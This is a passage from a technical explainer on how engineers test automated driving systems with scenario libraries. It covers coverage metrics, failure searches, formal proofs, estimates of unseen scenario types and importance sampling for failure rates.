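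In 819 of the recordings, a car ahead left the lane and exposed a slower vehicle (a "cut-out"). De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated each with ten starting distances, giving 8,190 runs per model. For the two threshold models, the simplified runs matched the originals poorly on which scenarios were failures, unless the simplification kept each car's average acceleration. They explain that even slight changes in acceleration could alter the result. The models are simple rules without perception, so these results are little guide to how often a full ADS would switch between passing and failing. They do show that small differences can change a verdict even without a neural network.

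The same experiment shows a problem that a finer grid cannot fix. When the simplified scenario assumed that a car ahead slowed at a constant rate, as in the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, many cases that had failed with the recorded motion passed. When it assumed that a car cutting in changed lanes instantaneously, mostly the opposite happened, and cases that had passed with the recorded motion failed. A developer could test every value of the speed and the average braking rate and still never test a car that brakes gently and then hard, because those parameters cannot describe that motion. De Gelder and Op den Camp want the regulation to make developers justify their choice of parameters.

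Adding parameters brings the scenarios closer to real traffic but makes the grid grow as in the table above. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore suggest also replaying some recorded scenarios without simplifying them, partly to check whether the chosen parameters are still adequate.

### What a coverage percentage measures

Since nobody can run the full grid, researchers have looked for ways to measure how much of the box a smaller set of tests covers. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues discuss giving each test a "coverage volume", a neighbourhood of values that it represents. Coverage is then the number of these volumes that contain a safe result, divided by the number needed to fill the ODD. They "optimistically assume" that the community has agreed on the size of the volume, which raises the question of L again.

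Weissensteiner and Stettinger start from how often each parameter value occurs in traffic, divide that distribution into sections and test one representative value from each. They propose two measures. The first is the share of real occurrences that falls in tested sections, for which they suggest a threshold such as 99.73%. The second is the variance within the sections, which measures how far the untested values lie from the tested value in their section.

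Weissensteiner and Stettinger need the variance as well as the coverage percentage because the percentage is easy to inflate. A developer could treat the whole range from 5 to 60 metres as one section, run a single test at 25 metres and report 100% coverage. Another developer who tested 50 narrow sections would also report 100%. The variance distinguishes these two cases, which makes it a clear improvement on the percentage alone. But it still measures distance between parameter values, and a small distance is reassuring only if the outcome cannot change abruptly between them. The method is deliberately independent of any particular ADS, so it cannot show whether such changes occur.

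Something similar applies to measures of variety. In *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) compare the paths of all the vehicles in each pair of scenarios and combine the differences into a score for the whole set. An engineer can use the score to avoid running 500 near-copies of the same cut-in. A diverse set is more likely to include a scenario in a failure region, but the score doesn't show how large a region the set could have missed.

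In *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) use knowledge of how vehicles behave to estimate a crash rate from very few tests, perhaps five or ten. They apply each test's result to all the points closer to that test than to any other, and weight it by how often those points occur. To choose the tests, they use surrogate models, simplified models of the vehicle that they can run over the whole range of parameter values in advance. In a cut-in scenario with two parameters, the distance between the cars and its rate of change, the estimates had smaller errors than those from conventional sampling.

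Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error, which holds if the real vehicle behaves like one of the surrogates. If it doesn't, they add terms for the difference, and they say part of it is impossible to eliminate. Tests with a surrogate that brakes by formula would not reveal that an ADS's camera loses the other car at 17 metres.

### Covering pairs and triples of values

Combinatorial testing takes far fewer runs than a full grid, which needs a trillion runs for twelve parameters with ten values each. Engineers require only that every combination of values for any two parameters appears in at least one run, whatever the other parameters' values. The twelve parameters form 66 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 6,600 in all. Each run covers 66 of these, so the engineers need at least 100 runs, and a standard mathematical construction does it in 121. Covering every combination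 of values for any three parameters takes at least 1,000 runs, and the same kind of construction does it in 1,331.

This works well for a defect that only a few conditions trigger. If the ADS fails whenever heavy rain coincides with a low sun, the 121 runs are certain to include a failure. If the failure also requires a dark car and a wet, curved road, the runs are much less likely to include one. Any four parameters have 10,000 combinations of values, and 121 runs contain at most 121 of them.

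Software engineers justify the method partly from experience. In failure reports from several kinds of software, no failure needed more than six specific conditions to occur together. Nobody has comparable data for automated driving, where a defect may depend on a whole pattern of light, shape and movement. Six-way coverage would also require at least a million runs if each parameter had ten values.

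Combinatorial testing doesn't cover the values between the chosen ones, either. If the engineers list gaps of 15 and 20 metres, the suite will combine each with every level of rain, but no run will use 17 metres. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues therefore use combinatorial methods to vary the make-up of the scenarios and sampling for the continuous parameters. They argue that, with existing methods, broad suites tend to miss edge cases, while suites focused on finding failures contain scenarios that are too alike.

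### Searching for failures

Unlike a grid, which fixes every test in advance, a search uses each result to choose the next test, so it can run more tests where the ADS seems to perform poorly. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of such methods, says they share a function that scores how critical each point in the box is. In a cut-in, the score might be the smallest time to collision during the run. The algorithm then tries new values near those with the worst scores, or where it has little information. Some methods adjust the upper and lower limits of the parameters to find a critical region instead of a list of points.

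Engineers often want to know where passing turns into failing. If the ADS passes at 20 metres and fails at 10, they can test 15, keep whichever half contains the change, and repeat. Ten steps locate the boundary to within about a centimetre. An evenly spaced grid would need around 1,000 runs for the same precision. With several parameters, the boundary becomes a surface. An algorithm then fits a statistical model to the results so far and runs the next test where the predicted margin is near zero or the prediction is least certain.

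A boundary found this way is useful to a developer, who can compare it with the limits of physics and see where the ADS fails in situations it could physically have handled. But halving the interval assumes that there is only one boundary. If the ADS also fails between 30 and 31 metres, the algorithm will never test those distances. Another method estimates failure probabilities across the whole parameter space. Weissensteiner and Stettinger describe it as effective for finding the limits of subsystems, especially the planner, but add that its grid becomes inefficient as the number of parameters grows.

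Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, searches over events during the scenario as well as its starting values. At each time step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a swerve by the other driver or an error in a radar reading. A probability model assigns a likelihood to each disturbance, and the algorithm searches for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure.

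It does this by reinforcement learning or a related search technique, with a reward for each simulated run. Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability, which is negative, so less likely disturbances lower the reward more. A run that ends without a failure also receives a penalty, which is larger the farther apart the cars stayed. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure earns the highest reward, provided the penalty is large enough. Suppose one crash requires three disturbances that each have a one-in-ten chance, and another requires three that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. If the disturbances are independent, the first sequence has a probability of one in 1,000 and the second one in a million, so the algorithm will favour the first.

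This makes the results more useful than those of a search that only minimises distance, which may return a crash in which every other driver behaves absurdly. But the ranking is only as accurate as the probability model. And the probability of a single sequence, even a likely one, is not the total probability of failure, which would require adding the probabilities of all the other failure sequences.

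### Proving that a whole region is safe

In *A Concept of Scenario Space Exploration with Criticality Coverage Guarantees* (2020), Hardi Hungar of the German Aerospace Center asks when a search can justifiably stop, given that simulation can reach only a tiny fraction of the concrete scenarios. He derives a coverage criterion from assumptions about how the ADS works internally and how to express the danger of a traffic situation mathematically. The simulator explores the scenario type until the tests meet this criterion. If some additional conditions also hold, the tests are then sufficient to assert that the system is safe.

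This is the right form for an argument about untested values, because it states what must be true of the ADS for a finite set of tests to be enough. Hungar proposed it as a concept, and in a later abstract, *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, he was still working out the details, implementing the method and testing it. Weissensteiner and Stettinger object to a coverage method that relies on assumptions about the vehicle's behaviour, because such assumptions are hard to sustain for a complete, production-ready ADS. Learned perception is the obvious difficulty, since an engineer can inspect a planner's rules but has no comparable way to establish that a neural network will detect a car everywhere between two tested positions.

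Formal verification does without test points altogether. The braking formula is enough to show how. Take all cut-ins with a gap of 15 to 20 metres and a closing speed of 4 to 6 m/s. Assume that the other car holds its speed, and that the ADS starts braking within one second and decelerates by at least 6 m/s². The remaining gap is smallest when the starting gap is shortest, the closing speed highest, the delay longest and the braking weakest. In that case it is

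15 − 6 × 1 − 6² / (2 × 6) = 6 metres.

One calculation has covered infinitely many concrete scenarios, including 17 metres, with no need for a grid.

Reachability analysis extends this idea to more complicated motion. Starting from a set of possible positions and speeds, the software computes a set that contains everywhere each vehicle could be after a tenth of a second, then after two tenths, and so on. If the sets for the two vehicles never overlap, no scenario in the region ends in a collision. If they do overlap, the result may be inconclusive, because the software usually makes the sets larger than the true ones to keep the calculation manageable. The engineer can then split the region into smaller pieces and try again.

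The proof holds only for the model, which has to be simple. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues rank formal methods above simulated sampling and road tests for scenario coverage but below both for realism, because detailed models quickly become too large to analyse. In the braking example, the proof assumes that the ADS reacts within one second. If the detector misses the other car for two seconds, that assumption is false and the cars may collide even though the proof is valid.

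Such a proof can still narrow what has to be tested. Once the engineers know that a one-second reaction is enough throughout the region, they no longer have to test the braking at every gap. They still have to test whether the ADS reacts within one second, which depends entirely on its perception and planning.

### When a search finds no failure

If engineers draw 3,000 cut-ins independently at random and none ends in a collision, the rule of three supports the conclusion that fewer than one cut-in in 1,000 ends in a failure. This bound requires no assumption about smoothness and is just as strong for twelve parameters as for three. (Importance sampling, which draws dangerous values more often and corrects for it afterwards, can reduce the number of runs.) The rule does not apply when a search finds no collision in 3,000 runs, because the algorithm selects those runs for a purpose rather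 than at random. Even with random draws, a failure could still occur at 17 metres, so long as failures of every kind are rare enough in total.

An unsuccessful search is some evidence that there are no failures to find. A good algorithm would probably have found a large failure region, and also a small one surrounded by near misses, because the scores get steadily worse towards it. Isolated failures are harder to find. If the ADS loses track of the other car only in a pocket one hundredth of the range wide on each of three axes, and drives normally everywhere else, the scores around the pocket look fine and don't guide the algorithm towards it. The search then does little better than random sampling, which would need about a million runs on average because the pocket fills a millionth of the box. The same abrupt changes that make it unsafe to infer a pass at 17 metres from passes at 15 and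 20 therefore also make failures hard to find by search.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger say that failure searches are valuable during development but cannot support general statements about how an ADS performs across its ODD. A developer can make a search that finds no failures more informative by first planting known defects in the software and counting how many the search algorithm finds with the same number of runs. If it finds only 12 out of 20, finding nothing in the real software is weak evidence that the software has no defects. If it finds all 20, the evidence is stronger, as long as the real defects are no harder to find than the planted ones.

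## How can anyone know that no kind of scenario is missing?

Even a thorough search of the parameter ranges of a cut-in scenario will never produce a mattress sliding off a trailer. If nobody has added falling cargo to the scenario library, none of the grids, searches or proofs that engineers apply to the library's scenario types will cover it.

Engineers can describe such gaps using the terms in ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality. It classifies scenarios by whether anyone on the project knows about them and whether they are hazardous for the particular ADS.

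| | Not hazardous for this ADS | Hazardous for this ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cut-in at 40 metres, which the ADS handles smoothly | A cut-in at 15 metres, where the ADS brakes late |
| Unknown | A hot-air balloon landing beside the road, which nobody thought of and the ADS ignores | A mattress on the road, which nobody thought of and the ADS fails to detect |

A developer can deal with known hazardous scenarios by repairing the software, or by narrowing the ODD so that the ADS never encounters them. The developer must first find the unknown ones, through expert analysis, randomised simulation and driving on real roads. Before release, the developer needs good reason to believe that the remaining hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, together pose an acceptably low risk.

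Developers have to judge how many kinds of scenario are missing without knowing what those kinds are. They can argue that the way engineers built the scenario library leaves out nothing important, or they can estimate from the scenarios already seen how much remains unseen.

### Deriving scenario types from principles

ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, divides driving into three tasks, which are perceiving the surroundings, deciding what to do and controlling the vehicle. Engineers then list what could disturb each task. Perception disturbances, such as fog, a low sun or dirt on a camera, degrade what the sensors pick up. Traffic disturbances are movements by other road users that force the ADS to respond, such as a cut-in. Vehicle disturbances, such as a crosswind or a patch of ice, act on the car itself.

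Engineers then create the scenario types by combining these elements. In a simplified version for motorways, they might list three kinds of road (a plain stretch, a merge and an exit), two things the ADS can be doing (keeping its lane or changing it) and four things a neighbouring car can do (cut in, cut out, speed up or brake). That gives 24 combinations, from which they remove any that cannot happen. The resulting list includes cut-ins at merges even if no test car has recorded one.

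This is a good way to find missing combinations, but it cannot find a missing list. A mattress on the road appears in none of the 24 cells, which cover neighbouring cars, until someone adds a list of objects that can lie on the road. It is hard for a disturbance to fall outside the division into perceiving, deciding and acting, since something that disturbs none of the three does not disturb the driving, but all the finer categories depend on what the experts thought of.

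The standard also requires an ADS to handle only scenarios that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, with preventability judged by what a competent and careful human driver could prevent. Without such a limit, the derivation would never end, because an engineer can always add another object or odd movement. The developer therefore claims only that the library contains every type of scenario a sensible engineer could have foreseen, not that it contains every type that can occur.

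*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for deciding which parameter values are reasonably foreseeable. It fits a statistical distribution to each parameter and accepts the range that holds 99% of it. Values outside that range can still occur fairly often. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) reports 2,992 cut-ins in highD, a dataset of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones filmed on German motorways, or about one cut-in every 13 kilometres. If 1% of cut-ins fall outside the foreseeable range, a vehicle meets one about every 1,300 kilometres, which a long-distance lorry covers in two or three days. Some of those cut-ins will be unusually gentle rather than unusually dangerous.

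Scenario types have no such distribution to cut off at 99%. Whether a mattress on the road is foreseeable remains a matter of opinion, which may well change after a vehicle hits one.

### What a finite list can establish

From 2022, the French transport ministry concentrated on methods for generating as wide a range of scenarios as possible. In September 2024, its transport directorate, the DGITM, held a seminar at which officials and technical organisations tried to draw up a finite list of the important ones. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) acknowledges that settling on a finite list is in tension with the aim of covering the widest possible range.

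The participants worked through seven families of scenario, including driving-test manoeuvres, common patterns in accident data, conflicts at junctions and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. They came up with a car door opening into the road, a child chasing a ball, and a cyclist falling off just ahead. Their lists went beyond existing ones, such as the 50 or so scenarios that the American road safety agency, NHTSA, had derived from crash data. The additions make the French list more useful, but they also suggest that such a list is hard to complete. If one seminar could add to the work of earlier experts, another would probably add more.

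A short list also has to have broad entries. One French entry, "Avoiding an obstacle on the roadway", covers the mattress, but also a brick and a sheet of cardboard, which look quite different to a sensor and call for different responses. DGITM leaves the manufacturer to identify the most severe concrete scenarios within each entry, reasoning that an ADS that copes with those will cope with everything milder. That may not hold for an ADS whose behaviour can change abruptly between neighbouring values, as the braking and perception examples showed.

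DGITM states that a safe response to every scenario on the list would not demonstrate safety. If it did, the regulator who chose the list would become responsible for whatever was missing from it. DGITM instead proposes using the list to check the manufacturer's analysis. If a listed scenario can occur in the manufacturer's ODD and the manufacturer has not considered it, an assessor has grounds to suspect that the analysis is inadequate. An assessor can therefore use the list to find gaps in a library, but not to prove that it has none.

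If two teams of experts list scenario types separately, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many types both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 40 types, the other lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found 30 of the first team's 40, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all types, the total is about 67. The two lists together contain 60 different types, so about seven are missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. For scenarios, the estimate of missing types is probably too low, because experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

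### Extracting scenario types from recordings

Recorded traffic can contain events that no expert would think to list, but only if they happened during recording. Engineers then have to check that their scenario types account for what is in the data.

De Gelder and colleagues did this for highD with ten categories, including following a car at steady speed, approaching a slower one, cut-ins and overtaking. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as if it were the automated one, and their software extracted more than 200,000 scenarios.

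They proposed four measures of coverage. Tag-based coverage compares the scenarios with the ODD. Engineers write down tags for its relevant features, such as "truck" or "in front, left lane", and count N(L, C), the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L. The coverage is then

(1 / (n × number of tags × number of categories)) × Σ min(n, N(L, C)),

where the sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category, and n is the number of examples the engineers want of each. Taking the minimum stops a common pairing from making up for a rare one. With 18 tags and n set at 10, coverage was 100%, because even the rarest pairing occurred 12 times.

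The other three measures compare the scenarios with the recordings. Time-based coverage is the share of moments when at least one scenario was under way. Actor-based coverage is the share of nearby vehicles that played a main part in some scenario. The last measure combines the two by counting a vehicle only for the part of its time nearby that it spent in a scenario.

About 75% of the moments in highD belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, either there was no other vehicle or no surrounding vehicle did anything that matched the ten categories. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding a category for a vehicle with no vehicle ahead of it would raise the figure to 100%. As in Glasmacher and colleagues' check, though, broad categories make a perfect score easy to reach, and false detections also raise the score.

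Actor-based coverage is harder to inflate and more informative. Every vehicle directly ahead and within 10 metres played a main part in some scenario. The share of vehicles that did so dropped when de Gelder and colleagues also counted those in other lanes or behind, and none of the ten categories included a main part for a vehicle two lanes away. The French list includes such a vehicle, a car that cuts in across several lanes.

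None of these measures can detect what the recordings lack. Because highD contains only the paths of cars and lorries, a mattress on the road would appear at most as an unexplained swerve. De Gelder and colleagues leave measuring completeness to future work.

Recordings and derivations tend to miss different things. Once an engineer lists "direction of travel" as something that can vary, the derivation includes wrong-way drivers, which 40,000 kilometres of recordings may well not contain. The recordings are more likely to include a strange but fairly common habit of local drivers that the engineer never imagined. Combining the two should give a better library than either alone, but both can still miss a scenario that is rare and hard to imagine.

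### Estimating what remains unseen

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, used the coupon collector's problem to address when to stop recording. The problem is to work out how many random draws it takes to complete a set, such as a collection of football stickers. Here the stickers are scenario types, each with its own probability, and every recorded scenario is a draw.

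Unlike the sticker collector, a developer doesn't know how many types there are. Hauer and colleagues therefore add one imaginary type, with an assumed probability p, to the types already found. They scale down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1, then simulate the collecting many times. The simulations give S, the number of scenarios a developer must record to have a chosen probability, such as 99%, of seeing every type at least once, including the imaginary one. If the developer has recorded more than S scenarios, a missing type with probability p or higher would very likely have turned up by now.

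They tried the method on four sets of types, three of them invented and one based on American driving data. In an invented motorway example, a developer had recorded 50,000 scenarios and found 45 types. Ruling out a missing type with a probability of one in 10,000 took 46,561 scenarios, so the developer could stop recording. Ruling out one with a probability of one in 100,000 took 512,982, about ten times as many as the developer had.

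The rule of three gives nearly the same results without any simulation. At 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3, so a developer needs about 46,000 scenarios to rule out a type that makes up one in 10,000. The number of types already found hardly matters. Hauer and colleagues got almost the same answers with 15 types as with 45.

The exception was an invented city example that included some very rare known types. The simulation required about 46,000 scenarios to rule out, with 95% confidence, a missing type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. The model is stricter than necessary in this case because the simulated collector had to wait for the rare types to appear, although the developer had already found them.

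Hauer and colleagues say that p is difficult to choose in advance. They also assume that the recorded scenarios are independent, but scenarios from consecutive minutes of the same drive are not. They warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains.

A less obvious problem is that the model covers only one missing type. Suppose that, on top of the familiar types, 1,000 kinds of odd event each make up one scenario in a million. Each is far rarer than one in 10,000, so by that standard the developer in the motorway example could still stop recording. After 50,000 scenarios, about 950 kinds would remain unseen, and together they would account for nearly one scenario in 1,000.

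The missing mass is the total probability, in real use, of all unlisted types. Alan Turing devised a remarkably simple way to estimate such a quantity during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. To apply the Good-Turing estimate, engineers count the types that have occurred exactly once and divide by the total number of encounters. If 10,000 recorded encounters include 12 types that occurred exactly once, the estimated missing mass is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. (This assumes that the library contains every type in the recordings.)

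This works because 12 of the 10,000 encounters would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, and the next encounter should be new about as often. The method also works for the 1,000 kinds of odd event. After 50,000 scenarios, about 48 of these kinds would have occurred exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.096%, against a true missing mass of about 0.095%.

An estimate that rests on 12 encounters is naturally uncertain. If N₁ types have occurred once and N₂ types twice in n encounters, the standard error is roughly

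√(N₁ + 2N₂) / n.

With 12 types seen once and, say, six seen twice, the standard error is about 0.05%, so the true missing mass could plausibly lie between 0.02% and 0.22%. The estimate also assumes that future traffic resembles the recorded traffic, and a new city or the first snow of winter would break that assumption.

If each encounter lasts ten seconds, a missing mass of 0.12% means that the ADS meets an unlisted type about once every 2.3 hours. That rate is less alarming given that 10,000 such encounters amount to only 28 hours of recording. More recording would lower the missing mass, but slowly. Showing that the missing mass is around one in ten million would take at least tens of millions of encounters.

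### How finely to define a type

Both statistical methods take the list of types as given, and their results can change completely depending on how those types are defined. If the engineers use only two types, motorway driving and everything else, each will probably occur thousands of times in 10,000 encounters. No type would then occur exactly once, so the estimated missing mass would be zero. If they treat every concrete scenario as its own type, all 10,000 occur exactly once and the estimate is 100%.

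Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) give a less extreme example in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*. They recorded 1,104 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator, cut it into 113,767 segments, and sorted the segments with several classifiers. A coarse classifier covered only the road, its signs and signals, and what the car did in relation to them. All of its classes had appeared after 12,233 segments. The full classifier also covered other road users, weather and time of day. Only 26% of its classes appeared in the entire recording, and 3,702 did not appear at all.

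Some of those 3,702 classes may be impossible, because Schallau and colleagues counted every combination of features as a class. In their recordings, for instance, overtaking never coincided with a red light. Other classes are probably missing because they are rare. With a classifier of intermediate detail, three-quarters of the segments fell into 15 of the 175 classes observed.

Ideally, each scenario type would be homogeneous, like Hamlet and Taylor's ideal test classes, but engineers seldom know in advance whether it is. An estimate of the missing mass therefore means little without the definitions of the types.

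Even with well-chosen types, the missing mass measures only how often unlisted types occur, not how dangerous they are. The missing 0.12% might consist entirely of pigeons and oddly shaped trailers, or it might include a lorry coming the wrong way. The 12 types that occurred once can give engineers some idea of what the unseen types are like, since they are probably similar. But if engineers know nothing about how the ADS would behave in unlisted types, they have to add the whole 0.12% to any upper bound on its failure probability per scenario.

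### Recent ways of measuring coverage

In their review of scenario metrics, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues group coverage measures by whether they give a percentage and whether 100% is realistically achievable. Measures with an achievable 100% give testers a stopping point, but they leave out scenario types that aren't on the list. Measures that include unlisted types have no clear stopping point. For example, testers can count the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in recorded data until the count levels off, but nobody knows at what level it should settle.

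Other recent work makes labelling recordings faster. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used 90,000 short scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles with safety drivers. They trained a large vision-language model to detect whether each of 68 types of traffic conflict was present in a scene, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce its labels from data that the vehicle's perception software had already computed. The small model takes about 7 seconds per scene, while a human takes 10 to 15 minutes. It scored 0.80 on a measure that combines missed conflicts with false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

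That is accurate enough to show a developer which conflicts are scarce in a dataset, but not for a Good-Turing estimate, which can depend on 12 encounters in 10,000. The small model missed about a fifth of the conflicts, and a few wrong labels could create or hide most of the types that occurred only once. The model is also limited to a fixed list of conflict types, so if a scene contains an unlisted type, its output can only be no to all 68 questions or a mistaken yes.

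In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represent each traffic scene as a graph, with road users as points and relations such as "following" or "opposite" as the links between them. They defined 18 small patterns by hand and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA. The patterns accounted for 62% of the road users. One pattern, a cut-out at an intersection, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones.

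Comparing the two sets of scenes is a practical way to find gaps in a simulated library, but it can't show what is missing from both. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that an unusual scene may stand out even if nobody has defined a pattern for it. This is a more promising way to find unlisted types, but the network receives only the information in the graph. Their graph includes vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, but would leave out an object such as a mattress.

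### What practitioners do

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company. The interviewees drew scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge, recorded data and automatic generation, and some said they continually added to their collections. None reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage was sufficient.

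The researchers found seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts, and none worked in the United States, so the study is weak evidence of how the big American robotaxi companies decide. A company could also have a method that its interviewee did not mention. Still, the nine worked in six countries, most of them at large manufacturers, where employees would probably have heard of a standard method if the industry had one.

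Without it, the interviewees relied on requirements, measures of coverage and performance, and engineering experience. Time and money also limited how much they tested. Two interviewees described a saturation rule, under which a company moves towards release once it has collected enough driving data and the system keeps behaving as expected. However, one of them found it hard to say how much road testing was enough. A company could make such a rule more precise by counting the scenario types it has met only once. If such types kept appearing, the company would not yet have seen most of the rare ones.

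## Can a failure rate be calculated from selected scenarios?

Suppose an ADS fails 20 of the 10,000 concrete scenarios in a developer's library, a failure rate of 0.2%. The developer could halve that rate without changing the software by adding 10,000 easy cut-ins at 60 metres that the ADS passes. The failure rate in a hand-picked library depends on the mix of scenarios as well as on the ADS, so it is not a failure rate for real driving.

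To get a failure rate, engineers have to replace the library's mix with the operational distribution. Zhao and colleagues define the failure probability per scenario as

θ = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx,

where f(x) describes how often concrete scenario x occurs in real use, and I(x) is 1 if the ADS fails in x and 0 if it doesn't. Grouping the scenarios by type turns this integral into the weighted sum from earlier, which adds up each type's frequency pᵢ times its own failure probability θᵢ. Here is an invented example with three types.

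| Scenario type | Frequency | Failure probability | Contribution to θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 0.90 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.90 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Cut-in | 0.099 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Object on the road | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All three | 1 | | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The raw failure rate from a scenario library can be too high or too low, depending on the mix of tests. A library with equal numbers of tests of each type would give an average failure rate of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than 100 times the true rate. A library with 99% following, 1% cut-ins and no objects would give about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the true rate.

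In the formula, θᵢ is the failure probability of type i under that type's natural mix of values. If engineers run most of their cut-ins at gaps below 10 metres, the share that fail is not θᵢ for cut-ins. The sum also includes only the types in the library, so the developer has to allow separately for the missing mass.

Weighting does not reduce the number of tests much, either. By the rule of three, even for following scenarios, which are the easy type, the ADS must pass three million randomly sampled tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million scenarios.

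### When the frequencies are wrong

If objects on the road make up 0.005 of scenarios instead of 0.001, and following makes up 0.896, the total rises to 6.9 × 10⁻⁶. This is 2.4 times the earlier estimate, although the ADS and its test results have not changed.

In general, moving a share δ of real driving from type j to type i changes θ by δ × (θᵢ − θⱼ). In this example, swapping some following for cut-ins hardly changes θ, but a small error in the frequency of the worst type changes it a great deal. The types that an ADS handles worst may well be rare, and the frequencies of rare types are the hardest to measure. If objects on the road do make up one scenario in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 recorded scenarios would usually contain between 4 and 17 of them, so engineers could easily estimate the frequency at anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.0017.

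The frequencies also change. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks, and consider keeping the operational distribution up to date for automated vehicles an open problem. The ADS may itself alter the frequencies. If it leaves long gaps ahead of it, other vehicles will probably cut in more often than they did in front of the human drivers in the recordings.

### How closely does a library match real traffic?

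Representativeness is how closely the mix of tested scenarios matches the operational distribution. A common way to measure it is the total variation distance. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the shares of each category in the library, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares in real traffic, the distance is

½ × (|π₁ − p₁| + |π₂ − p₂| + …).

The total variation distance between two mixes of scenarios is the largest difference between the two mixes in the probability of any group of categories. It ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no categories in common.

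Earlier methods mostly treated the mix in real traffic as known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, treat it as something to estimate from limited data. They begin with a prior belief about how common each category is, and give that belief the weight of n₀ imaginary observations. After n real observations, of which kᵢ fall into category i, the estimated share is

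(n₀ × prior share + kᵢ) / (n₀ + n).

Because nobody can say exactly how much weight the prior belief deserves, they let n₀ range from 5 to 20 and report an interval for the distance. A wide interval suggests that the developer needs more data on real traffic.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a worked example with 32 categories, which combine two kinds each of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. The library contains 1,600 artificial scenarios and deliberately includes too many difficult ones. The total variation distance is still between 0.0011 and 0.0045, which they interpret as a very good match.

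That result appears to come from the set-up. The distances vary with n₀ just as they would if the library's 1,600 scenarios had also been used as the observations of real traffic. Oversampling raises the share of urban scenarios from 40% in the prior belief to about 46% in the library, and this alone puts the library and the prior at least 0.06 apart. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that the library and the traffic estimate often come from the same limited data, which can hide shared biases, and they plan to address this. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it is not evidence that oversampled libraries are representative.

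Even if the distance really were 0.0045, it could be too large for estimating θ. The two sets of frequencies in the three-type example are 0.004 apart, yet one gives a θ 2.4 times as high as the other. The error in θ can be as large as the distance multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure probabilities among the types. A developer therefore learns more by putting the plausible range of frequencies into the weighted sum. In the example, a range of 0.001 to 0.005 for objects on the road gives a θ between 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.9 × 10⁻⁶.

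A scenario library doesn't have to be representative if the engineers know how often each type of scenario occurs both in the library and in the real world, because they can correct for the difference.

### Importance sampling, step by step

Importance sampling makes this correction for each concrete scenario. Engineers oversample dangerous scenarios, then reduce the weight of each failure in proportion to how much they oversampled its scenario.

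1. They describe real traffic with a distribution f(x), usually fitted to recordings.
2. They choose another distribution, f*(x), that produces dangerous scenarios more often.
3. They draw scenarios from f* and run them.
4. They give each run a weight, the likelihood ratio L(x) = f(x) / f*(x).
5. They add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs.

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is tight, with a gap below 10 metres, and the ADS fails in 2% of tight cut-ins and in no others. Its true failure probability for cut-ins is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. The engineers make half of their 10,000 runs tight. This makes tight cut-ins 500 times as common as in real traffic, so each tight run gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 100 of the 5,000 tight runs fail. Their weights add up to 0.2, and dividing by the 10,000 runs gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the true probability.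 Random sampling from real traffic would need about five million runs to produce 100 failures.

The average comes out right because f* cancels:

∫ I(x) L(x) f*(x) dx = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = θ.

The cancellation works only if f* gives some chance to every failing scenario that can occur in real traffic.

In theory, the best choice of f* would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every run would then have a weight of exactly θ, so a single run would be enough to calculate it. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing θ, but engineers can try to approximate it with the cross-entropy method. They run a batch of scenarios, adjust f* towards those that failed or came closest to failing, and repeat.

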